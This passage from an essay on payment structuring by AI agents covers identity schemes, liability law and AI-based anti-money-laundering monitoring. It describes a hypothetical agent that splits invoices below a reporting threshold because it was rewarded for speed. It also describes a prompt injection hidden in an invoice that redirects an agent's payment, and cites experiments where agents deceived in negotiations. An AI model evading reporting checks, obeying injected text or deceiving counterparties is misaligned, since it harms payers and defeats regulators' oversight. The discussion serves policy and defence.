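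Anthropic is describing its competitors here, and it does not identify a threshold that the accounts were trying to stay below. It also attributes the activity to companies, not to AI agents acting on their own. The description is still good evidence that one organisation can divide its activity among far more accounts than a laundering syndicate using many bank cards.

A payment rule can also group payments by the wrong party. Suppose banks must report a customer who sends more than $10,000 in a day. A company's agent starts 15 sub-agents, and each sends $800. The company has sent $12,000, but a bank that adds up payments by agent never sees more than $800. Suppose instead that a bookkeeping agent sends $4,000 for each of three unrelated clients. Adding up by agent gives $12,000 and triggers a report, even though no client exceeded the limit. To avoid both errors, the bank needs to know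 on whose behalf an agent made each payment.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), that link can fail when several people share one login, when an agent serves several people and nobody records who requested each task, or when an organisation's identity system does not connect agents with the people responsible for them. The paper recommends giving every agent a permanent identifier tied to a named owner, and describes the technology for this as mature.

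Those controls work inside one organisation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar controls that would work across the internet. Identity binding would check who a person or company is and link an agent to them. A separate agent identifier would distinguish one running copy of an agent from another, and could link sub-agents that divide up a task to the agent that created them. Existing login tokens cannot do this because each is valid for only one service.

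Under identity binding, a trusted intermediary could hold people's names privately and release them when the law requires it, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. But Chan and colleagues accept that any loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that criminals could steal identifiers. The identifiers are also useful only if enough other organisations recognise them.

A more serious problem is that people with something to hide will not volunteer. Arbel and colleagues note that even well-meaning users will prefer their agents to be hard to trace, since any of them might be liable if something goes wrong. A voluntary scheme would therefore mostly identify agents a monitor has little reason to worry about. Compulsory schemes depend on good identity checks, and Commonwealth Bank's online checks let people open accounts in false names.

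Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent and a responsible human "thin" identity, and compare it with rules requiring banks to know their customers. They think the law also needs "thick" identity, which would distinguish AI agents from one another as actors with stable goals. They argue that an owner often cannot predict or watch everything an agent does. If an employee of a supermarket chain went on a violent rampage, it would be strange if the law could punish only the chain.

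One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate. A court could then take its money, so the agents running it would have a reason to obey the law.

The certificates would make it easy to add up one such corporation's payments. But someone who owned ten of these corporations could split $100,000 into ten payments of $10,000, much as a Spanish owner can divide a firm in two to stay below the monitoring threshold. The monitor would still have to add up payments by owner.

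Other scholars doubt that creating new legal persons would solve the problem. In an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in such a role. A court may be able to do little about this afterwards, but a bank can refuse payments from any agent it cannot link to a customer.

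### Splitting that nobody intended

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to pay its suppliers and rewards it for paying them quickly. Currency transaction reports cover only cash, but suppose the reporting duty and the crime of structuring also applied to transfers. The bank flags transfers above $10,000 and holds them for two days while it prepares a report. After a few months, the agent has learned that small payments arrive sooner, so it pays a $24,000 invoice in three transfers of $8,000. Nobody told it to split the payment, and the company hasn't noticed.

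The government gets no report, just as when Ratzlaf bought his cheques. But section 5324 requires a purpose to evade the report. The finance manager knew about the report but did not split anything, and the programmers only rewarded speed. The agent split the payment in response to the delay and may have had no information about reports.

It isn't clear that the agent could break the law, even if its log contained the line "keep this below $10,000 to avoid the report". O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, explains that the law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so at present they have no legal duties to follow, even when told to follow the law.

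In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents that refuse to take illegal actions for their users. Such an agent should refuse to split money to avoid a report, which is structuring. It might still split a payment purely to save time, because a person who does that does not commit structuring. A legal duty written for agents could be simpler. For example, it could ban dividing one invoice into payments below the threshold, whatever the reason.

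#### Judging the result instead of the purpose

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes keeping people responsible without asking what anyone intended. Under this proposal, where the law requires an intention, it would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, liability would depend on whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Otherwise, a company could reduce its duties by replacing an employee with software.

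Ayres and Balkin also explain that the law often requires a guilty mind because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may give up harmless or valuable activities. The US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, when it held that prosecutors had to show that the defendant understood the effect of his messages. Ayres and Balkin argue that the reasoning doesn't extend to today's AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and don't hold back out of fear.

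In the payments case, a court would ask what precautions the company had taken. The company could check in a few minutes whether the agent's payments bunched below $10,000, and could use a simple control to prevent the agent from dividing an invoice. A company that did neither might be liable even though nobody there wanted to evade a report. Ayres and Balkin cite a Senate bill from December 2023 that takes a similar approach to securities law. The bill would remove the need to prove intent, but protect anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

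One objection is that the people behind the software can still be scared away from legitimate transactions. For example, a customer may have agreed to pay a builder in instalments of $9,000 as the work progresses. If a court looks mainly at the pattern of payments, the customer's lawyer may advise against using an agent or paying in instalments. A reasonableness standard would let the customer explain the contract, but only after the expense of an investigation.

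Another difficulty is that reasonable care covers only risks that somebody could have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence when AI agents injure people, predicts that developers will say they could not have foreseen the novel or obscure way in which an agent caused harm. It argues that accepting this defense would put the responsibility in the wrong place. The defense would be particularly weak in the payments case, because people have split payments to stay below thresholds since at least the nineteenth century.

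In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more cautious about criminal punishment. They warn that stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far could damage the credibility of criminal law, and suggest that civil liability or a regulatory penalty will often be more suitable. They would still allow prosecution of people who knowingly took a substantial and unjustified risk by deploying an agent, or who deliberately avoided finding out what it did. The finance manager might be in this position after seeing the three $8,000 payments and deciding not to ask about them.

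Gervais and Nay also ran experiments in which agents used deception in negotiations and kept pursuing a goal as obstacles built up. They argue that as such evidence accumulates, companies will find it harder to say they did not know the risk.

For the payments case, a fine on the company, with a defence for reasonable precautions, seems better than a criminal charge. The company controls the reward and can easily inspect the payments. Owners cannot watch every decision an agent makes, as Arbel and colleagues point out, but a company can still notice that no payment ever exceeds $10,000.

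A similar question arises when the customer is the victim. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical small business that lets an agent pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster hides text in an invoice telling the agent to use different bank details, and the agent does so. British law allows people to consent to payments in advance, but it is unclear whether consent to settle invoices covers a payment redirected in this way. The rules on refunds for fraud also refer to deceiving a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived only software.

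### AI on the monitor's side

Banks can use AI to link the parts of a split transaction that fixed rules treat separately. *CyberAId* (2026), a design for AI security systems in finance, states that rule-based monitoring at electronic-money companies produces too many false alarms and is poor at catching sophisticated structuring. It proposes a shared map of payments across electronic wallets, bank accounts and cards.

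Suppose someone sends $9,000 to each of five people, and each of them sends $8,900 on to the same account. No payment exceeds $10,000, and the original sender never pays the final recipient directly. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* calls this pattern "scatter-gather" and proposes a method for finding it. The routes alone prove little, since an employer whose five employees rent from the same landlord is connected to that landlord in the same way. The amounts and timing of the payments help to tell the two cases apart.

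AI could also apply a standard to far more cases than U.S. Bank's 32 investigators could. An AI reviewer could read every account's history and assess whether the customer seemed to be avoiding a report, without first filtering by a fixed amount.

Current models are not yet good at investigating money-laundering alerts. In December 2026, *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reported a test by Bretton AI, which sells AI services to banks. Fourteen models investigated 79 alerts. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and write a record that the bank could defend.

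| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Pass rate of the best model, Gemini 4 Argon | 43% |
| Pass rate of Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% |
| Pass rate of GPT-6 Astra | 34% |
| Decisions that matched those of human analysts, all models | 65% |
| Average pass rate in cases with ten or more counterparties | 13% |

The last figure is the most worrying for the use of AI to catch splitting, because dividing money among many people produces this kind of case. Most of the models' wrong decisions came from poor judgment rather than misreading the data. Eight of the 14 models missed cases that needed escalation more often than they flagged harmless ones.

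The test treats the human analysts' decisions as correct, though analysts can disagree or make mistakes. It also used only cases that a bank's system had already flagged. A reviewer that agrees with analysts 65% of the time could still find some suspicious accounts just below an alert threshold, like those in U.S. Bank's tests. The danger is that a bank might instead use such a reviewer to replace investigators.

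People can also game an AI reviewer. If it gives each account a risk score and the bank investigates only accounts that score above 70, the bank has a hidden threshold again, and anyone who can see the outcomes can search for it. If the bank uses a model that anyone can buy, some people may learn how it judges cases without dealing with the bank. Customers can also mislead a reviewer that reads text they write, as with the agent in RUSI's invoice example.

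Random human checks on the cases that the AI clears would make splitting harder to get away with. Suppose investigators check a random 2% of cleared transfers. Someone who splits money into 200 transfers then has a 98% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.98^200), compared with 2% for a single transfer. If one check is enough to uncover the scheme, splitting increases the risk of being caught.

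An investigator often won't recognise the scheme from a single $500 transfer, because the transfer looks ordinary. If an investigator who reviews one transfer recognises the scheme only 5% of the time, the chance of detection falls from 98% to about 18%. To do better, the investigator has to see the other 199 transfers too, which requires someone to have linked them.
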